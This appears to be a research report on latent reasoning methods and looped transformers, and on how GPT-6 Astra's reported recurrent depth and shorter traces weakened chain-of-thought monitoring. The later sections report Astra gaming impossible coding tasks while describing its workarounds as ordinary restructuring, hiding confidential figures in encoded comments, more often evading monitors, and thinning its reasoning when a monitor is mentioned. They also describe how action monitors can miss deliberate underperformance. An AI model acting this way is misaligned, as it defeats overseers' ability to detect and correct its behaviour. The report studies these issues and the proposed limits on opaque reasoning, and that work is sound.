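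A developer who wants more depth could also add 20 new layers, which would cost the same arithmetic per token as the loop. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference by training 116 small models with one, two, four or eight loops. All had the same total depth, and the researchers compared them at equal training compute. The results fit a rule for how large a looped model effectively is:

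effective parameters = parameters used once + *r*^0.46 × looped parameters,

where *r* is the number of loops. If looped layers were as good as new ones, the exponent would be 1. If repeating them did nothing, it would be 0. In the 60-layer example, the effective size is 40 + 2^0.46 × 20, or about 67.5 layers' worth, for the arithmetic of 80. A conventional model of that size should predict text equally well with about 16% less arithmetic per token. In the researchers' own example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops matches a conventional one with 580 million, but costs as much to train as one with a billion.

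These figures measure how well a model predicts text, so they may understate the benefit of looping for reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models were worse at prediction and factual knowledge but matched or beat conventional models on reasoning tests. Under the rule fitted in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), however, looping can add only a limited number of effective parameters, no matter how many times the layers run.

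### Comparisons with text that is already short

Fair comparisons are hard to find. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that latent methods often change the amount of computation as well as replacing text with hidden states, so either change may explain a better score. The text baseline may also be needlessly long, in which case shortening it would achieve some of the saving without hidden states.

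CODI's experiments happen to include both long and short text. Shen and colleagues trained models on solutions in ordinary sentences and on the same solutions reduced to equations. *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the comparison more deliberately, on a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-14B. The model takes some latent steps first, then switches to written reasoning that builds on the cached latent states. For the training data, a stronger model summarised the idea behind each solution in a few sentences and wrote a shortened trace. The latent phase replaces the summary. The researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary text model on the same shortened traces.

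| Model and test | Ordinary text | Shortened text | Latent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8K | 0.36 s, 34.8% | 0.17 s, 44.1% | CODI: 0.06 s, 43.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 1.62 s, 54.1% | 0.73 s, 61.6% | CODI: 0.27 s, 55.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 15,730 tokens, 70.0% | 12,687 tokens, 73.3% | LaTER: 10,575 tokens, 80.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 3,472 tokens, 93.4% | 3,014 tokens, 94.0% | LaTER: 2,541 tokens, 96.4% |
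| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 6,301 tokens, 62.6% | 5,885 tokens, 61.1% | LaTER: 3,885 tokens, 63.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, MBPP+ (programming) | 2,144 tokens, 82.0% | 1,817 tokens, 78.0% | LaTER: 1,717 tokens, 82.8% |

CODI was about 5.9 times as fast as reasoning in full sentences but only 2.7 times as fast as reasoning in equations. Switching from sentences to equations therefore achieved about two-thirds of CODI's time saving, and it raised accuracy. On Llama, switching from equations to CODI gave the remaining speedup but lowered accuracy by six points.

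LaTER's token counts include the latent steps, so the saving does not come from leaving them out. On AIME 2025, shortened traces alone account for 59% of the total reduction, and the latent phase accounts for the rest. The share from shortened traces varies widely between tests, from 17% on GPQA to 77% on MBPP+. LaTER was more accurate than the shortened-text model in all four rows, although the gap on AIME's 30 questions is two correct answers.

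LaTER replaces very little of the text with latent steps. Its training examples average about 41 latent steps. If it uses a similar number on AIME, well over 99% of its 10,575 tokens are still written text. The saving comes mainly from shorter text after the latent phase, perhaps because the latent steps have already produced a plan.

The text model in this comparison saved only 7–19% across seven tests, even though its training traces were about 39% shorter than the originals on average. Reinforcement learning has done better on models of the same family, saving 28% and 40% in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, while LaTER saved 20–38%. The reinforcement learning models lost one to three points of accuracy and LaTER mostly gained some, so LaTER may still offer the better trade-off, but the experiments didn't include a text model trained with a length penalty.

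*Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, by Jiang and colleagues, did include such models. It proposed Latent Reasoning Tuning (LRT), which adds a separate network with 0.6 billion parameters. This network takes the main model's hidden states for the question and produces 256 latent vectors in a single pass. The main model then generates its answer from the question and those vectors. Producing the vectors all at once takes far less time than generating 256 text tokens.

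With a limit of 512 tokens on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, LRT averaged 44.9% over five tests. NoThinking averaged 42.3%, and the two models trained for brevity, LC-R1 and ShorterBetter, averaged 40.2% and 39.0%. At 1,024 tokens, LRT barely led LC-R1, 48.58% to 48.53%. The lower limit also favors LRT because the researchers enforced it by cutting traces off, and neither LC-R1 nor ShorterBetter was trained to fit its reasoning within a particular limit. A model with that training, such as L1, would have been a stronger baseline.

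The researchers also timed Qwen3-1.7B on 64 problems from MATH-500. It took 71.1 seconds per question with full reasoning, 14.6 seconds with reasoning switched off and 11.8 seconds with LRT. Switching reasoning off saved 95% as much time as LRT did. In the accuracy tests, it also scored higher than LRT on MATH-500 (66.1% against 60.9%), though LRT had the higher average across all five tests.

These timings, like CODI's, come from running one question at a time on one chip. They are a good guide to how long a single user would wait, but less so to a provider's costs, because providers batch many requests together.

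### Training costs and model size

Latent methods usually need written solutions to learn from, so researchers still have to produce them. Coconut starts with ordinary written reasoning and replaces it with latent steps one stage at a time. When Hao and colleagues skipped these stages, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 14.4%, slightly below the score without any reasoning. CODI needs a written solution for every training problem, and LaTER used 69,745 shortened traces.

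Training on latent steps is also slower than training on finished text, because a chip can process finished text in parallel but has to compute latent steps one after another. A model with six latent steps needs seven passes in sequence, the last one for the answer. This is still practical for small models. Training CODI took about 36 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for GPT-2 and 48 hours for Llama 3.2 1B. Training with Arora and Zanette's length penalty took about 20 hours on four or eight chips, for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

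LRT leaves the main model's weights unchanged and trains only the small network, on eight A100s. Its reinforcement learning ran for 100 steps with rollouts capped at 2,048 tokens, which avoids the very long rollouts that slow down ordinary training. The developer can also switch LRT off and return to written reasoning on hard problems.

Developers usually have to choose recurrent depth before pretraining, although researchers have also converted existing models. Geiping and colleagues trained their model on 800 billion tokens and needed no special reasoning data, which is an advantage over the other methods. To limit computation, they calculated the weight updates from only the last eight loops. Schwethelm and colleagues found that shortcuts of this kind lower the exponent in their rule from 0.46 to 0.38, so each loop becomes less useful. Carrying several parallel streams of information between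 loops raised the exponent to 0.65. Yang and colleagues used a million GPU hours to train their family of 7-billion-parameter models with one to four loops.

Most of the evidence for replacing text entirely comes from small models. CODI kept 99% of the accuracy of written reasoning on GPT-2 but only 90% on the larger Llama model. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced CODI and Coconut on models with up to 4 billion parameters. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reported large speedups and accuracy close to that of written reasoning on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

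The method in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) may offer the best trade-off among these newer methods. It kept 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning and was 3.9 times as fast. In the same test, CODI kept 94% and was twice as fast as written reasoning. But in *When Shallow Wins* (2026), a model scored 58.5% with latent reasoning and 68.5% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

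LaTER also has results on larger models, because one version needs no training and works on any reasoning model whose weights are available. This version cut OLMo3-32B-Think's token use on AIME 2025 by 22% with no change in accuracy. On MATH-500, it saved 18% of tokens but lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 93.6%. Gains on one model therefore don't carry over reliably to another.

### Substitutes or complements

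If shortened text and latent reasoning are substitutes, progress on one leaves less for the other to save. Hao and colleagues' motivation for Coconut supports this view, since they argue that most tokens in a reasoning chain serve only to make the text fluent. Length penalties, terse training examples and prompts such as "no proper grammar" remove the same tokens without changing the model's design. Two-thirds of CODI's time saving disappeared when it was compared with concise text made up of equations.

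The opposing view is that a developer can shorten the text and also add latent steps. LaTER, for example, was shorter and more accurate than a text model trained on the same concise traces. GPT-2's results with CODI also suggest that latent steps can help even when the text is already very short. Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's latent steps into words and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-2 to write them out, as in "20, 7, 27". That copy scored 34.0%, or 35.7% when it also wrote symbols such as × and +. CODI scored 43.7%, so its latent steps evidently held useful information that the decoded numbers left out.

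A hidden state can in principle hold far more information than a token, which conveys about 17 bits. In Geiping's model it contains 5,280 numbers, or 84,480 bits at 16 bits each. The measured advantage is much smaller. CODI replaced 25 tokens of equations with eight positions, including its two markers, a ratio of about three to one. A model has to learn to store information in a hidden state and retrieve it, and so far models seem to use only a small part of the capacity.

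Yang and colleagues conclude that looping and written reasoning are complementary, because text breaks a problem into steps and looping improves the computation within each step. With two loops and no written reasoning, their model scored 35.4% on LiveCodeBench. After further training to write out its reasoning, it scored 62.3%. They report that written reasoning did not improve the model without loops on these tasks, and that looping alone gave only single-digit gains.

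This experiment supports the claim about accuracy better than any claim about compute. The looped model did about twice as much arithmetic per token as the model without loops, and the researchers don't report how many tokens the written reasoning used. Surprisingly, written reasoning didn't help the ordinary model at all, though it helps most models on such tasks. That model may have been too weak to benefit. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, scores rose from 43.0% with one pass to 64.4% with two, then fell to 27.6% with three. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to their parallel design, in which each loop works from the previous token's state, so ordinary looping might allow more passes before scores fall.

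### Parallel search and random sampling

The strongest theoretical argument for latent reasoning is that it can perform several operations in one step. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) treats a calculation as a network of small operations. Its size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the previous one's result. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can happen together, then two, then the last one.

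They proved that a model with a chain-of-thought can do such a calculation in a number of steps proportional to the calculation's size, since it writes one result at a time. Coconut and looped transformers need only a number of steps proportional to its depth, because one hidden state can hold several results. For the eight numbers, the chain-of-thought takes roughly seven steps and the latent model takes three. If every operation depends on the last, depth equals size and the advantage disappears. The latent model may also need many more parameters, because it has to be wide enough to do the work in parallel.

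On synthetic tasks, a looped transformer evaluated arithmetic expressions with 99.4% accuracy after four loops, while a model that wrote 64 reasoning steps reached 82.5%. In computing the edit distance between two strings, the looped model reached 90.7% after eight loops, but written reasoning reached 94.8% after 64 steps.

A loop in this comparison takes more computation than a written step because it recomputes the whole sequence, whereas a written step computes one new token and reads the rest from the cache. Xu and Sato argue that the comparison is still fair for waiting time, because reading the cache leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Their argument is reasonable for one user on one chip, but a provider with large batches would use the idle capacity for other customers, so the extra arithmetic is a cost to the provider.

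Hao and colleagues' Coconut was an early practical example of parallel search. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of facts, Coconut scored 97.0% with 14.2 tokens, while written reasoning scored 77.5% with 49.4. In one puzzle, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one branch after the first latent step. After the second, it preferred a continuation of a different branch, at 0.87. The researchers interpret this as the model keeping several paths open and dropping the bad ones later.

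In the paper's own control experiment, a version with the same staged training but no latent steps scored 95.5% on ProsQA with 8.2 tokens, so most of the gain over written reasoning seems to come from the training schedule. The latent steps mattered more on GSM8K, where removing them lowered accuracy from 34.1% to 21.6%, but written reasoning was more accurate than both versions there.

Written reasoning has an advantage over latent reasoning because the model picks each token at random from its probabilities. Latent steps involve no random choice, so the same question always leads to the same hidden states. Xu and Sato proved that this randomness lets written reasoning estimate some quantities that latent reasoning can't. For example, it can estimate the number of solutions to certain logical formulas by trying random cases and counting. The proof relies on a standard conjecture that randomness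 helps with such problems.

Randomness also matters in ordinary use, where people often improve accuracy by sampling several traces and taking the most common answer. Shen and colleagues therefore list its absence as a limitation of CODI. Reinforcement learning depends on randomness too, since a model learns nothing from a group of identical attempts. LRT gets around this by sampling the written answer that follows its latent vectors, but the vectors don't vary.

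### Spending the savings on more reasoning

Cheaper reasoning may lead people to use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. This could restore the pressure to cut costs that shorter text had relieved. If a developer cuts the cost of a trace from 8 cents to 4 but then makes two attempts at each problem, it still spends 8 cents per problem.

Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B increasing limits for written reasoning, and its average score over five tests rose from 56.0% at 1,024 tokens to 62.6% at 2,048 and 69.6% at 4,096. LRT scored 59.6% with a 1,024-token limit, which was better than written reasoning at the same limit but worse than written reasoning at 2,048 tokens. As long as accuracy rises this steeply with more tokens, someone who saves tokens on one problem has a reason to use them on a harder one.

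The total possible saving from a latent method also depends on how many problems customers submit. In the first break-even example, shortening the text reduced that saving from 9 cents per problem to 4. If the lower price led customers to submit three times as many problems, the possible saving would be 12 cents for each problem they used to submit. Demand would have to grow by a factor of 2.25 to cancel the effect of shortening. It is uncertain whether demand would grow that much, and if it grows by less, shortening still removes some of the pressure to adopt a latent method.

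Among recent commercial models, Claude Fable 5.1 used more tokens than its predecessor, while GPT-6 Astra used fewer. Extra reasoning also has diminishing returns, as Fable 5.1 showed by gaining little at its highest effort level. At some point, more reasoning isn't worth its price, even when tokens are cheap.

Savings from latent reasoning could rebound in the same way, but current latent methods gain less from extra steps. CODI's accuracy peaked at six latent steps. Doubling LRT's vectors from 256 to 512 lowered the average score of Qwen3-1.7B by 1.5 points and raised that of Qwen3-8B by only 0.3. For now, a developer with spare computing power would probably gain more from longer text.

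## GPT-6 Astra and the reported use of recurrent depth

Most of the evidence on latent reasoning comes from small research models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, may be a leading commercial model that uses it. Astra still writes a chain-of-thought, so at most part of its reasoning happens outside text.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

According to Hashim, the news site The Information reported two days before the release that OpenAI had built Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the method was recurrent depth and that OpenAI had used it for only part of the model.

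OpenAI's own documents are much vaguer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, doesn't mention recurrent depth in its sections on training and monitorability. It refers once to "any architectural changes", without naming any, only to deny that they explain one particular result. On its launch page, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

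OpenAI has not disclosed how many layers Astra has, which layers repeat, how many times, or whether the number of repeats depends on the problem. These details determine how much reasoning the model can do between written tokens. Any conclusion about the effect of Astra's architecture therefore depends on press reports being right.

### A limit of twice GPT-4's depth

A remark attributed to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, roughly bounds the depth of computation, putting it "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of layer computations that must run in sequence for each token, counting every repeat of a looped layer.

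OpenAI never published GPT-4's number of layers, but suppose it was 100. Astra would then do at most 200 sequential layer computations per token. If it answers immediately, it is limited to those 200. If it first writes 8,000 tokens, each one can carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so the longest possible chain is 8,000 × 200, or 1.6 million computations.

If a problem needs a chain of 400,000 serial steps, a model with a depth of 100 has to write at least 4,000 tokens, and one with a depth of 200 at least 2,000. Doubling the depth halves the minimum but is far from eliminating the text. Feeding hidden states back in as input, as Coconut does, would be a much bigger change, because the chain could then keep growing without any text.

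Real traces could shrink by more than half, since models don't use every pass fully. A step that is slightly too long for 100 layers might take 30 tokens to write out, and a deeper model could skip all 30.

OpenAI's tests also suggest that Astra needs text for long reasoning. The researchers chose mathematics problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 output tokens, then asked it to solve them secretly while it worked on a programming task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always noticed. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. Because the researchers picked problems that required written reasoning, the test shows that such problems exist but not how common they are. Astra also scores higher on Artificial Analysis' index with reasoning switched on, which suggests that text still helps.

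### Lower cost or more ability

Astra is faster than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI estimates that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. This comparison reflects every change between the two models, so it can't isolate the effect of looping. OpenAI also sped up the software through which the model operates a computer, and it advertises a 1.9-fold speedup from the new model and the faster software together. That roughly matches the drop from 75 to 40 minutes, so the software may account for some of it.

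Astra's tokens cost customers five times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol's, so Astra is cheaper only if it writes less than a fifth as many. OpenAI may be taking a higher margin, but it clearly didn't use whatever it saved to offer a low price.

Kahn, like Hashim, describes recurrent depth as a way to make a model more efficient. Efficiency and ability are hard to separate, because a developer can use the same improvement to match an old model with less memory or to build a better model with the same memory. But looping is an odd choice for a developer that wants only to reduce computation, because its advantage over adding new layers is that it saves parameters.

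If the reports are right, OpenAI may have used recurrent depth to get more ability from a model of a given size, or to get the same results at lower cost by replacing text with hidden computation. The evidence fits both motives, but it fits the first better, because OpenAI sold Astra as its most capable model, at a high price. OpenAI does advertise Astra's ability to solve problems "with fewer written steps", but this is weak support for the cost motive, since a better model with an ordinary architecture could also do that.

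Astra's release is more relevant to the last premise of the cost-motive argument, that the developer values the benefit more than what it loses along with the text. OpenAI knew before the release that Astra was harder to monitor but released it anyway, acknowledging the problem on launch day in its *Safety overview* (2026). It justified the release by saying that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

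### Shorter traces and weaker monitoring

OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability with the evaluation suite it introduced in 2025 and three newer tests. Astra performed a task, then GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The researchers varied what the monitor could see and scored its answers with g-mean², which combines how well it detects a behaviour when present and how well it recognises when the behaviour is absent.

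| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap on long traces |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row came from length. Astra's traces were shorter and often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were almost empty. At medium effort, Astra's traces were much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and it scored lower on almost every test.

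On three tests, the gap mostly closed when the researchers compared longer traces of equal length. The tests used programming tasks that the models could pass only by cheating, a secret side task, and health questions with missing evidence. A developer could therefore recover some monitorability by paying for more reasoning. At Astra's price, lengthening a trace from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens would cost another 10 cents.

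Longer reasoning didn't help enough on two other tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions in which the patient states an opinion. The patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the medical argument in its trace looked independent of that opinion. Little's models behaved similarly after training for shorter reasoning.

When Astra cheated on the impossible programming tasks, it often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. But such euphemisms make short traces less useful, because a monitor has less context for working out what they mean.

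Astra's better score in the second row partly reflects a real improvement. On the patient-opinion test, Astra more often mentioned the opinion in its final answer, so the evidence had moved from the reasoning to the output. In the secret side task, however, Astra scored better because it was worse at concealment. It put confidential figures into conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

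The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how readable Astra's reasoning was. AISI found that it was more compressed than GPT-5.6 Sol's and had more unclear phrases, though it was still generally understandable. Preliminary evidence suggested that the reasoning might become harder to read later in long tasks.

In tests that encouraged models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also sometimes wrote less reasoning when the prompt merely mentioned a monitor.

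### What Astra can do without writing

No-CoT capability is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. AISI measures it as a time horizon. It estimates how long a strong student would need to solve each of a set of competition mathematics problems, then finds the solving time at which the model is right half the time when it has to answer immediately.

Before the release, AISI estimated Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 3.6 minutes, a ratio of 8.6. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's later findings, gives a December estimate of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for any earlier model. The minutes measure how hard the problems are for people, while Astra answers in one forward pass.

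AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the September estimate. A test is contaminated if its problems, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. This is a bigger concern here than in most tests because the easiest way to answer without written working is to remember the answer. Competition problems are also widely available online. The same concern applies to the December estimate if it uses the same kind of problems.

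OpenAI also found in its own tests that Astra could do many more tasks with reasoning switched off, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number. So contamination may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

The result matters for oversight because a model can do any task within its no-CoT capability without leaving reasoning to read, so a monitor has to rely on the model's actions. Actions are often enough to expose destructive behaviour, but they are much less useful when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one.

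A depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's doesn't correspond directly to an 8.6-fold increase in the time horizon. A student may spend most of a half-hour finding the right idea, while a model that recognises the idea at once may need only a short calculation. The increase therefore doesn't show that Astra does 8.6 times as many steps in its hidden states.

### How better pretraining shortens text

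Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers measure its success with perplexity, which is

exp(average of −log *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

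Writers leave out steps, so a language model has to do some calculation internally to lower its perplexity. For example, to predict "90" in "The bakery sold 60 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday, 90 in all," a model has to calculate that half of 60 is 30 and add it to 60 in its forward passes, because the 30 never appears in the text. A model that predicts such sentences better can do more of these steps without writing them down.

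Better pretraining changes what reinforcement learning later rewards. Suppose a model gets a problem right 98% of the time when it writes out a certain step and 60% of the time when it skips the step. A reward for correct answers strongly favours writing it. If better pretraining raises the 60% to 98%, both versions earn the same reward, so the reward no longer favours writing the step.

Equal rewards alone don't shorten the text, but other parts of training can. Liu and colleagues showed that the standard GRPO loss favours shorter correct answers. A cap on rollout length does too. The model may also imitate expert writing, which tends to omit obvious steps.

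OpenAI may also have penalised length. The company is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure came from directly grading the chain-of-thought, but it is unclear whether this covers a penalty on token count, which wouldn't involve grading the content of the reasoning.

### Competing explanations for the decline

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on reading its models' reasoning. First, models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so the reasoning it tries to leave unsupervised is less clearly separate from the text it supervises. Second, models have become better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining has made them much smarter even without written reasoning. The last two reasons follow from greater general ability, and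 none of the three concerns the models' architecture.

*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains a large part of the decline, but not necessarily all of it, and argues that OpenAI overlooks the possible role of pretraining data. Other critics suspect that the reported looping contributed.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the change in controllability. That claim covers only controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. High controllability is a warning sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. Longer traces are harder to control, so OpenAI compared traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol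 in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

Controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, which supports OpenAI's view that architecture wasn't responsible. But OpenAI has not ruled out architecture as a cause of Astra's no-CoT capability or its shorter traces, which are the changes looping would most plausibly produce.

In November, a larger investigation, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), gave some support to both sides. It examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and controllability, which it treated as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

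| Factor | Main effect in OpenAI's study |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Better no-CoT reasoning |
| Some architectural changes | Better no-CoT reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Model-generated training data | Can increase controllability |

The first row supports Pachocki's account of pretraining, and the second supports the critics' suspicion that architecture can matter. In its summary, OpenAI doesn't name the architectural changes or estimate how much of Astra's decline they caused. The last row is closer to the critics' point about data, although text that other models wrote is only one kind of training data.

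Pretraining and architecture are also hard to separate as explanations, because repeating layers lowers perplexity for a given number of parameters. Some of the benefit of better pretraining could therefore come from looping. A cleaner test would be to train two models to the same perplexity, one with loops and one without, and compare what they can do without writing out their reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which looped models did relatively better on reasoning than on prediction, which suggests that loops would still make a difference.

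AISI's December findings help distinguish a general trend from something specific to Astra. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked how the properties that make models monitorable changed across AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. Many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says oversight is increasingly important because developers can't yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended.

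凤凰网科技 reports that several recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. Greater ability and shared training methods explain a trend across models more easily than one model's architecture does.

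The increase in no-CoT capability looks different because it was so abrupt. A change in architecture could produce such a jump, but so could an unusually large improvement in pretraining, and contamination could exaggerate it. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning caused much of the rise in controllability, while better pretraining, perhaps helped by looping, made more of the written reasoning unnecessary.

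If pretraining is a major cause, avoiding recurrent depth would slow the decline but not stop it. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Going by micjm's data, GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor, seems to write even less. Shorter traces caused most of Astra's decline, so its successor could well have the same problem, but length alone can't establish this.

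### Proposed limits on opaque reasoning

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the European Union's code of practice turns this into a filing to the EU's AI Office. The filing gives regulators information but doesn't limit what a developer may build.

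Limiting latent reasoning requires a way to measure it. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops a measure that researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest chain of dependent computation that a model can do without putting anything into readable text. Redwood also wants companies to disclose how far their architectures allow latent reasoning.

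Counting layers gives a crude version of the measure. The table does this for a model with 60 layers.

| Design | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 layers |
| 20 of the layers run twice | 80 layers |
| Six latent steps before the answer, as in Coconut | 420 layers |
| 1,000 latent steps before the answer | About 60,000 layers |

A limit of 200 layers would allow modest looping but prohibit long reasoning in hidden states. A developer could comply without revealing its whole design, and an auditor could check the layer count before training began. If the remark attributed to Pachocki is accurate, Astra would be near the lower end of this range.

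A depth limit doesn't cover pretraining, so two models with the same 60 layers can still differ greatly in what they can do without writing out their reasoning. A limit on the no-CoT time horizon would cover the effects of both depth and pretraining. But developers could measure the horizon only after training, contamination could distort the measurement, and the limit would penalise any general improvement in ability. Using both limits would probably work better than using either alone.

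The Next Web reports that Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability. A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable could lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, so a shared limit is easier to accept than a unilateral one. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls for companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Until such rules exist, Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues on grounds of accountability that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI systems.

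Since its first reasoning model, OpenAI has tried to avoid supervising the reasoning process, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. In the system card, OpenAI also promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't commit to keeping the reasoning in text, and the alternatives it lists include monitoring a model's internal activity and training models to confess. The card gives no number for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it.
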